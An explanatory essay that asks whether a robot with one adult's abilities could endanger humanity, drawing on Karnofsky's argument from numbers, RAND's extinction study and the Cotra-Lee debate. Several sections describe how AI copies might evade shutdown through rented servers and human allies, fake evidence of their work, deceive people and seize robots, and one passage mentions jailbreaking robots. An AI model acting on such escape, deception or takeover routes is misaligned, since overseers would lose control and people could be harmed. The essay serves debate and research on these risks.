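# Could a human-level robot threaten human survival? The arguments about bodies, numbers and human emotion

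## The question and the words it turns on

Researchers, company executives and governments have argued for some years about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed it. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field. A narrower question is whether a robot that thinks and works about as well as one competent adult, and no better, could threaten human survival.

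One adult cannot kill eight billion people by hand, and neither could a robot of equal ability. But the people who did the most harm in history did most of it by giving orders to others, which suggests that such a robot might still be a threat. How far these observations apply to a robot depends on what "competent adult", "robot" and "endanger" mean, and writers on AI use these words in more than one sense.

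Many readers will first have met the question in fiction. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*). In the play, artificial servants revolt and kill most of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of making more of their own kind. The philosophers Loh and Loh, in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, describe the artificial slave as the idea that later guided the development of robotics. The robot uprising became a stock plot of magazines and films, which need an enemy with recognisable motives and a fight that either side could win. Researchers' scenarios need neither, and usually contain no uprising. In them, people die because a machine pursues a goal that takes no account of them, not because it hates them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared this to engineers flooding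 an anthill for a hydroelectric project without any malice towards the ants. Researchers also do not expect a long war against humanoid soldiers, since a machine that set out to kill everyone would have quicker means, such as an engineered disease.

### Human-level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually exact account of what it would mean for a machine to equal a person. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is the common name for an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human being's. Under the paper's definition, a system qualifies if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. It divides thinking into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and the storage of new long-term memories.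 Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100 per cent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Stronger models have since replaced it, but its result illustrates how, on this test, excelling at one ability cannot make up for lacking another.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure "human-level AI" against one educated person. It needs the abilities that educated individuals commonly have, but it doesn't need the combined knowledge and skills of all of them, which distinguishes it from "economy-level AI". *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints a sample of other definitions, including OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone who uses OpenAI's definition when asking whether human-level AI is dangerous is asking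 about something much stronger than one adult, and may well reach a more alarming answer for that reason alone.

Neither the ten abilities nor the score covers the body. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and the sense of touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. A system could therefore score 100 per cent and be unable to open a door. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for defining AGI by the "cognitive tasks" that humans can do, which appears to exclude walking. For a robot, "human-level" has to mean able to do roughly what a competent adult can do, in both thought and physical work, without being superintelligent. A human-level robot electrician, for example, would have to pass the licensing examination, find the fault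 in a house it had never entered, crawl under the floor to reach the cable, and explain the bill to the owner.

Real machines are unlikely to match this description exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models of 2025 had what they call a "jagged" profile, falling short of an educated adult overall but far surpassing one at some tasks. A robot that equalled an adult on average might be clumsy on stairs and outstanding at chemistry, and its skill at chemistry could affect the danger more than its average ability. "No better than an adult" is therefore a simplifying assumption for isolating what ordinary ability could do, not a prediction about the first capable robots.

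Calling a robot human-level also leaves open what it would try to do, because the term describes only what it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, contains the objection that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A robot that repairs wiring on request and otherwise stands still has an adult's ability but undertakes nothing on its own.

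### Embodied AI

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) use the title term for AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. Their examples include driverless cars and machines that deliver packages, patrol public places as security guards or look after residents in homes for the elderly. Embodied AI combines the body of a factory welding arm, which has little autonomy, with the reasoning of a chatbot, which has no body. Perlo and colleagues admit that companies use the name partly as marketing, to set recent products apart from traditional robotics.

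The definition does not require a human shape, so the robot electrician could have four arms and wheels. According to *Social Robots and Society*, people who write about robots today do not usually mean artificial humans in factories. But humanoid machines are again attracting heavy investment, and Tesla has converted car assembly lines in California to build them, the journalist Shah reports in *They're coming for our bodies* (2026).

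### Catastrophe, disempowerment and extinction

"Endanger everyone" can refer to several outcomes. A catastrophe kills a great many people but leaves survivors, though writers on AI don't agree on how many deaths make a catastrophe. Extinction is the death of all humans. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people. In a population of a little over eight billion, more than 800,000 would survive. Vermeer reckons that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this disease would count as a catastrophe, even though it would be deadlier than anything in recorded history. It would cause extinction only if whoever released it, or some further cause, also reached the communities that had shut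 themselves off.

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, and it can happen with or without mass death. For example, people might live in comfort while machines run the power supply, the courts and the armed forces, and no election, strike or order could take any of these back. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) describe something close to this when they list "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" separately from large-scale social harm and from malicious use. Rule by a few people who own the machines would be a different case, because humans would still make the decisions, even though most people would have no say in them. Perlo and colleagues warn that the owners of robots could gain political power as employers come to depend less on workers.

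Disempowerment could also come before extinction and make it easier. One participant in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, an essay replying to Vermeer's team, argues that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. A system with lasting control could also wait as long as it liked. On this view, Vermeer's team skipped the most important step by asking only whether an AI system could kill everyone.

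The answer to the opening question depends on the outcome a person has in mind. Nuclear war is the clearest case. Vermeer's team concluded that a nuclear war started by an AI system would be a cataclysm but would probably leave some people alive, so it would be a catastrophe but probably not extinction. Catastrophe is also the outcome that a robot with one adult's abilities might come closest to causing alone, given the right access, such as a job in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Anyone who claims that a robot could cause extinction has to explain how even people in the most isolated villages would die. Disempowerment raises a different problem, because anyone who fears it has to explain how a machine with the abilities of one electrician would take control of a country's power grid and army, which it could hardly run without many other machines or many obedient people.

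### Force, labour and influence

In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep operating without human support, because the collapse of society would not by itself kill everyone. The first requirement concerns motive, and the other three correspond roughly to the force, social influence and labour that a robot could contribute to a disaster.

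Force is harm or seizure that the robot carries out itself. Perlo and colleagues point to research on jailbreaking, in which a cleverly worded request gets past a system's safety rules. This can work on robots already on sale, as it can on the language models inside them. They warn that an attacker could use it to make a robot detonate explosives or run into people. The robot would be using force in that example, although the intention would be the attacker's. Taking over a chemical plant through its computers also counts as force, even though the robot doesn't use its body, because no person has to agree to it.

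Labour is work that would otherwise need people. Its danger is easy to overlook because it may hurt nobody. Perlo and colleagues note that human strength and energy currently limit how much food people can grow and how much shelter they can build, and they suggest that robots with AGI could automate all physical work. This matters for survival because a machine that relies on people to mine its metals and repair its power lines would lose that support if those people died. Čapek's robots faced a similar problem when they killed the people who knew how to make them.

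Social influence means a robot getting people to do things, whether by argument, payment, threat, deceit or friendship. It includes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and manipulation, which bypasses or exploits their judgement. A robot's physical presence may matter here regardless of its strength. Perlo and colleagues expect that a body and human-like features could deepen the dependence some people already have on chatbots, and that people may fall in love with such machines and suffer when somebody alters them or resets their memory.

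A robot could get into a locked laboratory by breaking down the door (force), working there as a technician with a key (labour), or convincing the night guard to let it in (influence). Robots' own strength, skill and numbers limit what they can do by force or labour, but influence lets them also use other people's strength, keys and authority. Influence does not strictly require a body, since a chatbot could telephone the guard.

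### Two arguments about emotion

Emotion enters the debate by two routes, which readers often confuse.

The *susceptibility argument* is that people decide partly by feeling and grow attached to things that seem to have feelings. A robot that could arouse and exploit people's feelings might therefore get them to drop safeguards or do harm on its behalf.

The *missing-restraint argument* is that guilt, empathy and horror hold most people back from atrocity, even where an unemotional calculation might favour it, and that a robot without emotions would lack these restraints.

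Part of the confusion comes from writers who use both arguments together. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2009), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz imagines a hacker who uses a household robot to trick its affectionate owner into buying things, and adds that the robot will probably not be capable of feeling bad about it. The owner's affection is part of the susceptibility argument, and the robot's lack of remorse is part of the missing-restraint argument. The neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry uses only the missing-restraint argument. In Bangor University's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023), he warns that a decision-maker without emotion or empathy would be "the perfect psychopath".

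Either argument could hold without the other. A robot with a real capacity for guilt might still sway people through their fondness for it, perhaps sincerely believing that it was helping them. A robot with no feelings might run a chemical plant for years without speaking to anyone, so human susceptibility would play no part in whatever went wrong. The relevant evidence also differs. Experiments on how people respond to machines can test the susceptibility argument. The missing-restraint argument depends on what holds people back from atrocity, and on whether a machine could have some other restraint instead.

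## One robot, many copies and the threshold of extinction

The simplest objection to the idea that a human-level robot could end humanity is that no human has done so, though some have wanted to kill as many people as they could. *The main goal of my work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the death tolls of attacks by individuals and small groups. The deadliest on its list, that of September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000 people. The worst biological attack, the anthrax letters of the same year, killed five. A robot with one adult's abilities would face the same limits as these attackers. It could be in only one place at a time, it would need money and materials, and the police would outnumber it once anyone noticed what it was doing.

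The objection holds unless something multiplies the robot's power. Its program might run in many copies at once, it might get a weapon that lets one operator kill millions, or it might gain human followers.

A weapon multiplies a person's power as much as a robot's. The essay predicts that new technology will eventually let a small group kill everyone by biological means, although such attacks have killed only five people so far. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in David Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), similarly worries that as biotechnology spreads, the growing pool of people who can use it becomes more likely to include someone who wants a worldwide catastrophe. If Ord is right, one human-level robot would add one member to that pool. Nearly all of the danger would come from the weapon, and if one robot could kill everyone with it, one skilled person could too. Robots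 would increase the danger mainly through their numbers, because a manufacturer could add millions of them to the pool, but that would matter only if some of them had a reason to attack.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if they were no cleverer than people. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of humanity. Bostrom and others had already described how a superintelligence might do this with inventions and strategies beyond human reach.

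Karnofsky starts with an AI system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He then supposes that many such systems want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. He asks what would happen if they did, and leaves the question of why they would want to for other essays. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards, much as Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows that no single user has to spend again. Whoever trained the first human-level system would therefore already have access to enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky concludes that if the copies came close to humanity in number, matched people in skill and worked together against them, humanity would have "a civilization-level problem".

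The estimate of how many copies comes from a single division:

copies running for one year = computation used in training ÷ (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, so the training hardware could run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. He put the world's working-age population at about five billion, so the copies would equal about 6 per cent of it (he gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent). They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the United States armed forces by more than a hundred to one. He also expected the number to grow, possibly into the billions, as the copies earned money to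 rent more hardware and found ways to run themselves more cheaply.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Karnofsky took his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain, and he chose a version in which such a system arrives around 2036. The result is a projection about a machine that did not exist, so it is of little use for estimating how many copies of any present system a data centre could run. It also depends heavily on its inputs. Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run one copy was about ten times the figure Karnofsky used. Changing only that figure would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million, although Cotra's central assumptions also included a larger training run, which would raise the number again.

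One reader of the Cold Takes essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Cotra's report could be wrong by orders of magnitude, because a machine might use computation much more or less efficiently than a brain does. Another asked what would happen if a developer spent 99 per cent of its budget on training, leaving almost nothing for running copies. Someone replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had succeeded, and that computing would get cheaper anyway. This seems right for a system that can earn a skilled worker's wage. Even 30 million copies acting together would outnumber any army, so the weaker part of the argument is the assumption that they would act together.

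### What copying does not multiply

Karnofsky's copies are software. Copying a program can take seconds, and the copy has all the original's skills from the start, whereas a human electrician needs years of training. But a factory has to build the motors, joints and battery of each robot body. Three hundred million copies of the robot electrician's program could diagnose faults over the telephone, write software, trade shares and deal with customers, but each would need a body to crawl under a floor. Copying therefore multiplies a robot's thinking and social influence, but it multiplies force and labour only as far as machines already exist for the copies to operate or people are willing to act for them.

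Copying a program does not create the computer it runs on. Each working copy needs processors and electricity, which mostly come from data centres that people own and can switch off.

Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the copies but doesn't find it very reassuring. He asks readers to imagine that another planet had about as many people as Earth, all of them skilled, and that they were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. They could make money by trading, pay or threaten people to get their help, and operate robots and military equipment by remote control. He suggests that AI systems would try to avoid being switched off by finding a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that nobody would shut down. Human allies could rent these in their own names. Copies on a company's servers could also fake evidence that they were working for the company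 while they did something else.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level systems. He describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because any system that broke into enough poorly guarded servers could make a few copies of itself, earn money, rent more servers and make more copies. This is the closest his essay comes to the case of a single robot. The robot's body would hardly matter, because copies of its program would be running on servers elsewhere. But each stage would have to succeed without anyone noticing, and a system with only human-level skill would make mistakes, as people do.

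The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, found that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the feared behaviour.

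### Would other AI systems stop them?

One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems and could use them to defend themselves against any that attacked, so no single attacker would have an advantage over everyone else. Karnofsky calls this "balance of power" objection reasonable in the case of one country or company acquiring a new weapon. He thinks it fails if AI systems in general have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. The defenders' own systems would then join the attack, and the balance that mattered would be between all AI systems and all humans.

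The reply depends heavily on coordination, which readers of the essay questioned. One suggested that even a small difference in goals might break an alliance between two powerful systems, and that their rivalry could give people time to react. The same reader conceded that a war between AI systems might still go badly for humans, much as wars between humans rarely leave animals in charge. Another reader asked why systems developed slowly, for different purposes and in different settings, wouldn't vary in their goals as much as people do. One tentative answer in the discussion was that systems built by very similar methods may turn out more like each other than like humans.

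Copies of one program seem the best candidates for such an alliance because they start out identical, but identical code does not guarantee a shared goal. Two copies of the same chess program will each try to beat the other, since each plays for its own side. Copies of a human-level system that worked for rival firms might also compete if their goals were tied to their employers' success. They would be much more likely to unite if they shared a goal about the world as a whole, such as keeping AI systems from being switched off. Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies having something like this shared goal.

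He also doubts that warning signs would save people, because in civil wars and revolutions populations can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. One reader replied that the comparison could favour humans, because a civil war divides people whose interests conflict, whereas nearly everyone would have a reason to resist a takeover by machines. But the reader added that people have often failed to cooperate against global problems even when they had good reason to.

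### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Karnofsky's argument is about defeat, which includes captivity, so it could succeed without showing that everyone would die. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer's team at RAND, considers only extinction. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. For nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet, they asked whether an AI system could kill every human if it tried, not whether it would try. They did not estimate a probability because they doubted that such forecasts help governments make decisions.

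Nuclear weapons were judged the least likely means of extinction. The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI system launched them all, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that ended the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This finding applies to existing arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agrees with it in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*, but thinks a determined country could build an arsenal capable of causing extinction.

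The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill almost everyone it infected. Judging by the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the full report is more cautious, and the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. In both accounts, the main obstacle is physically reaching communities that had isolated themselves. An AI system would need human helpers or capable general-purpose robots to do that.

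The most alarming scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, but admitted it was unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever did this would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale while hiding their purpose from international monitors, which would be beyond one robot and difficult even for a government.

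The team thought that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would require all four of the capabilities Vermeer lists. These include persuading or deceiving people into helping the AI system, but also managing later without human maintainers. The team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". One human-level robot could not keep it running, and neither could millions of copies without bodies, unless AI had already become self-sufficient, with machines to do all the physical work.

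Considering the three methods separately may also understate the danger. The team noted that a disease would not have to remain more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. A small population in a ruined world would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The strongest complaint in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* is that a future AI system would have no reason to confine itself to three methods that humans had thought of. Some commenters answered that critics should then name a fourth. The study can show that particular methods are hard but not that there are no others, and nobody can test a claim about unspecified methods. The complaint is more persuasive about superintelligence than about a human-level robot, which by assumption would think of the same kinds of plans as people. Millions of copies doing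 research for years might find something new, as large groups of scientists do, but a single robot probably wouldn't.

### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

Most people live in or near cities connected by trade and travel, so one disease or one failure of the food supply could reach billions of them. The survivors would be people these connections did not reach, such as islanders, submarine crews and villagers in remote mountains. They would know about the danger and take precautions. Meanwhile, the attacker would be losing the airports, factories and power lines that had made the first deaths possible. Each further step towards extinction would therefore be harder than the one before.

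A forecasting tournament whose results appear in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means killing all but about one person in 1.6 million. The paper uses the forecasts to calculate the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one happened, would end in extinction. The probability is 0.2 per cent based on the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, and 3.9 per cent based on those of specialists in the subject. These figures differ by a factor of about twenty, so neither deserves much confidence. But by both groups' forecasts, even a deliberately designed disease would almost always leave at least 5,000 survivors.

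Philosophers have a further reason to distinguish catastrophe from extinction. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad recalls Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation, and probably would, whereas the second would leave no later generations.

Thorstad is also among the critics who think that writers on extinction have overstated its likelihood. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered disease within a century at one in thirty. Such a catastrophe would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, whether or not it killed everyone. Thorstad considers estimates of between 1 and 3.3 per cent too high. His evidence that experts generally agree with him is fairly thin, since it comes from a few groups of health and security researchers. But anyone who claims that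 a disease could end humanity has to explain more than how it would start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every extinction argument must show why attempts to stop the disaster would fail and why no group would survive or adapt, and that evidence for one step doesn't count as evidence for the rest. By that standard, Karnofsky's calculation supports a claim about how many copies could exist but doesn't establish the later steps.

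Some researchers mean extinction literally. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, Axios reports in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other figures quoted as the risk of extinction also include outcomes other than extinction. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone could give a high number while expecting people to live on under the control of machines.

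### Taking control with fewer deaths

Extinction may also be the wrong test because a conqueror seldom needs to kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* illustrates this with the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombs killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. If AI systems could take control with so few deaths, RAND's findings about survivors would matter much less, because isolated villages could not win back the power supply or the army.

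One commenter objected that this unfairly changes the question, since Vermeer's team had deliberately limited itself to extinction. That is a fair defence of the team, but it doesn't answer the argument about control. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a similar change among people who give great moral weight to the far future. They now pay more attention than they did a decade ago to AI risks that would leave humanity alive. She suggests that progress in AI safety and worries about American government may explain some of the change, but thinks social pressures within the group may also have contributed.

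Disempowering humanity would require less than extinction, but how much less is uncertain. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Rotterdam is also a less helpful precedent than the death toll suggests. The Dutch surrendered because a large army had already invaded and more cities could be bombed. Germany then governed the country with the help of Dutch officials, and lost it five years later. Few people had to die for the country to fall, but a great many had to fight, keep order and run the offices.

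## What a body adds and what it costs

Germany could hold the Netherlands because it had soldiers and officials there. An AI system that tried to take control of a country, or to kill everyone, would also need someone or something to act for it physically. A robot's own body would add little to its power to attack people, because a program without one could use other machines or hire helpers. But doing the work of the people who keep AI running would take millions of bodies.

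### Acting without a body

The idea that a machine must have a body to destroy humanity owes much to *The Terminator*, a film about a killer cyborg. In 2021 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said such a scenario was unlikely in the coming decades, if ever, according to Gulf Times. But the group did see an existential risk in letting machines make life-and-death decisions, which they can do without looking human.

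Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that a large population of AI systems could take over the world. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says the best counterargument is that they would have no bodies, but he doesn't find it convincing. AI systems could seize existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build their own fleet of robots. He adds that they might not need any physical presence, because people already do many things for others they have never met. A program with an ordinary adult's abilities could rent a warehouse by email, hire a driver through an agency and pay an electrician to wire the building, all without revealing that it was a machine.

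*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case about superintelligence. A clever enough system could gain control of robots by hacking them or deceiving their operators, or AI companies might simply give it control. The later such a system arrived, the more robots there would be for it to control. It might not need robots at all if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

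Both arguments assume abilities far beyond one adult's. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working much faster than a person. Laboratory assistants can do only as much harm as their instructions allow, and a system with one adult's knowledge of biology could tell them much less. A human-level system could still hire and deceive people from a distance, as the copies in Karnofsky's essay would.

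Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of Foundation Future Industries, thinks an AI system intent on destroying humanity would be far more likely to use drones or nuclear weapons than humanoid robots, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. His American company builds a humanoid called Phantom for commercial and military use. He was speaking to the reporter behind Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) about whether AI might take control of armed robots. In the fuller account in Investor.bg's *Подготвят задвижвани с AI хуманоидни роботи за бойното поле*, he guarantees that such a system would not send 100,000 humanoids. He considers "AI terrorism" a more immediate danger, meaning people misusing widely available AI models for cyberattacks or disinformation.

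Pathak has an obvious commercial interest in presenting his product as the lesser danger, but his reasoning about weapons is plausible. A walking machine is a slow and expensive way to kill large numbers of people, and he promotes Phantom for missions that require precision, such as those where soldiers must avoid hurting civilians. But his remark covers only the use of force, not work such as repairing a power station, which a missile can't do. The weapons he names also might not kill everyone, since RAND's researchers expected a nuclear war to leave survivors.

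A body would also have disadvantages for a robot that wanted to do harm. Police could find the robot, block its path and take away its charger, whereas a program might have copies running on servers in several countries. A body would be most useful where the robot had no networked machine to take over and no person willing to help, such as in a locked store of virus samples. Even there, the robot would face the same limits as a human intruder. A body is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the threat.

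### Why an AI system would still need workers

Bodies matter more for the work that keeps AI running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when machines could do all of this work themselves. Cotra, whose earlier report supplied the framework for Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies, now works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on robots for years.

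Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems combined with mines, factories, chip plants and robots that together need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep increasing their numbers. She suggests imagining that a plague killed every human. Self-sufficient AI would keep its power plants running and repair whatever broke. It would also expand, digging up quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips.

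An AI system that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would lose the infrastructure it ran on, as RAND's researchers also expected. Cotra therefore thinks AI would probably need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, and she expects self-sufficiency to come late in AI's development.

This is reassuring only if the AI system aims to keep running and understands what it depends on. A system might overestimate how long its power would last, or have a goal that didn't require it to survive. A person who didn't care what happened to the machine might also use it to spread a disease. But even a system that wasn't trying to keep running would have to reach the last human survivors before its power failed.

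Dependence on human workers also doesn't protect people from disempowerment. A ruler that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and obedient, but not to leave them free. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI model makes all the important decisions while people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers at reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

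The number of people an AI system would need therefore matters. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions to sustain today's AI systems. She can imagine a later stage when millions of robots do most of the work and only thousands of people do the rest. Lee thinks thousands is much too low, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If AI needed a metal from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine to do whatever the robots couldn't. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or, like the robot electrician, crawl through narrow spaces to reach a cable.

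Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it needs as that number falls. Once the number reached thousands or hundreds, she argues, a takeover might need only a small group of people who had been coerced or willingly changed sides. If it stayed in the tens of millions, an AI system would have to win over or control a workforce the size of a large country's, and a strike could stop the takeover.

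### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and possibly sooner. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20 per cent.

Lee bases his caution on how slowly other robots have spread. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that such machines seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that making them reliable took more engineering than expected, that they needed human maintenance, and that the business wasn't very profitable.

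Lee drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, software from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly. Nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent, or one failure in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects the company will need years more to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

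To survive without people, robots would have to do the last 1 per cent of the work themselves, but businesses have little reason to automate it. Lee notes that a factory can often buy a simple robot that does 90 per cent of a task and pay someone to put the box of parts beside it. He expects robots and people to remain complements in this way for a long time. In his view, the economy could become almost fully automated and still be unable to run without people.

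Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, one at a time. AI models then learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. She thinks robots could change in a similar way as developers train them on a wider range of physical tasks. The comparison gives her view some support, but it assumes that training data for physical work will become as plentiful as text, which is disputed.

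#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee raises another difficulty, which is that workers have tacit knowledge that no textbook contains. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Tacit knowledge exists throughout the economy.

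Cotra replies that companies would have good financial reasons to train AI systems to do these workers' jobs, so the systems might have the knowledge before the workers disappeared. She also suggests that future systems might be intelligent enough to work things out from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving. Lee wonders how much anyone would gain from automating a plant where machines probably do the routine tasks already. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, answers that a shortage of trained staff seems to be holding back new chip plants in America, and Cotra adds that demand for AI chips is already straining Taiwan's main manufacturer, TSMC.

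For robots that are only human-level, Cotra's first reply is the stronger one. Robots no better at learning than people would face the same problem as the people in Lee's story, and might take just as long to solve it. Their one advantage would be that after one robot had learned to run a machine, its developer could copy the skill to the others. But the first robot would still have to learn the skill, which would be easier if the Taiwanese expert were alive to teach it.

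Cotra's forecast rests only partly on robots. She can also imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-reproducing machines. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to do without people, but thinks a completely new technology might take decades to develop. This route has little to do with a human-level robot, which wouldn't be superintelligent.

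### From ten thousand robots to a hundred million

In the debate, Cotra asks what would follow if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and production doubled every year. If manufacturers start at 10,000 robots a year, which is roughly the figure she uses for current production, then output after *n* years is:

annual output = 10,000 × 2ⁿ

To reach 100 million a year, output would have to grow 10,000-fold, which takes a little more than 13 doublings (2¹³ is 8,192).

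| Years of doubling | Robots built that year | Total built since the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 630,000 |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 20.5 million |
| 13 | 81.9 million | 163.8 million |
| 14 | 163.8 million | 327.7 million |

These figures make the two forecasts look closer than they first seem. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which ten years of doubling would supply. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, and 13 years falls within that range. But he doesn't believe a working prototype exists yet, so their main disagreement about production is over when the scale-up starts.

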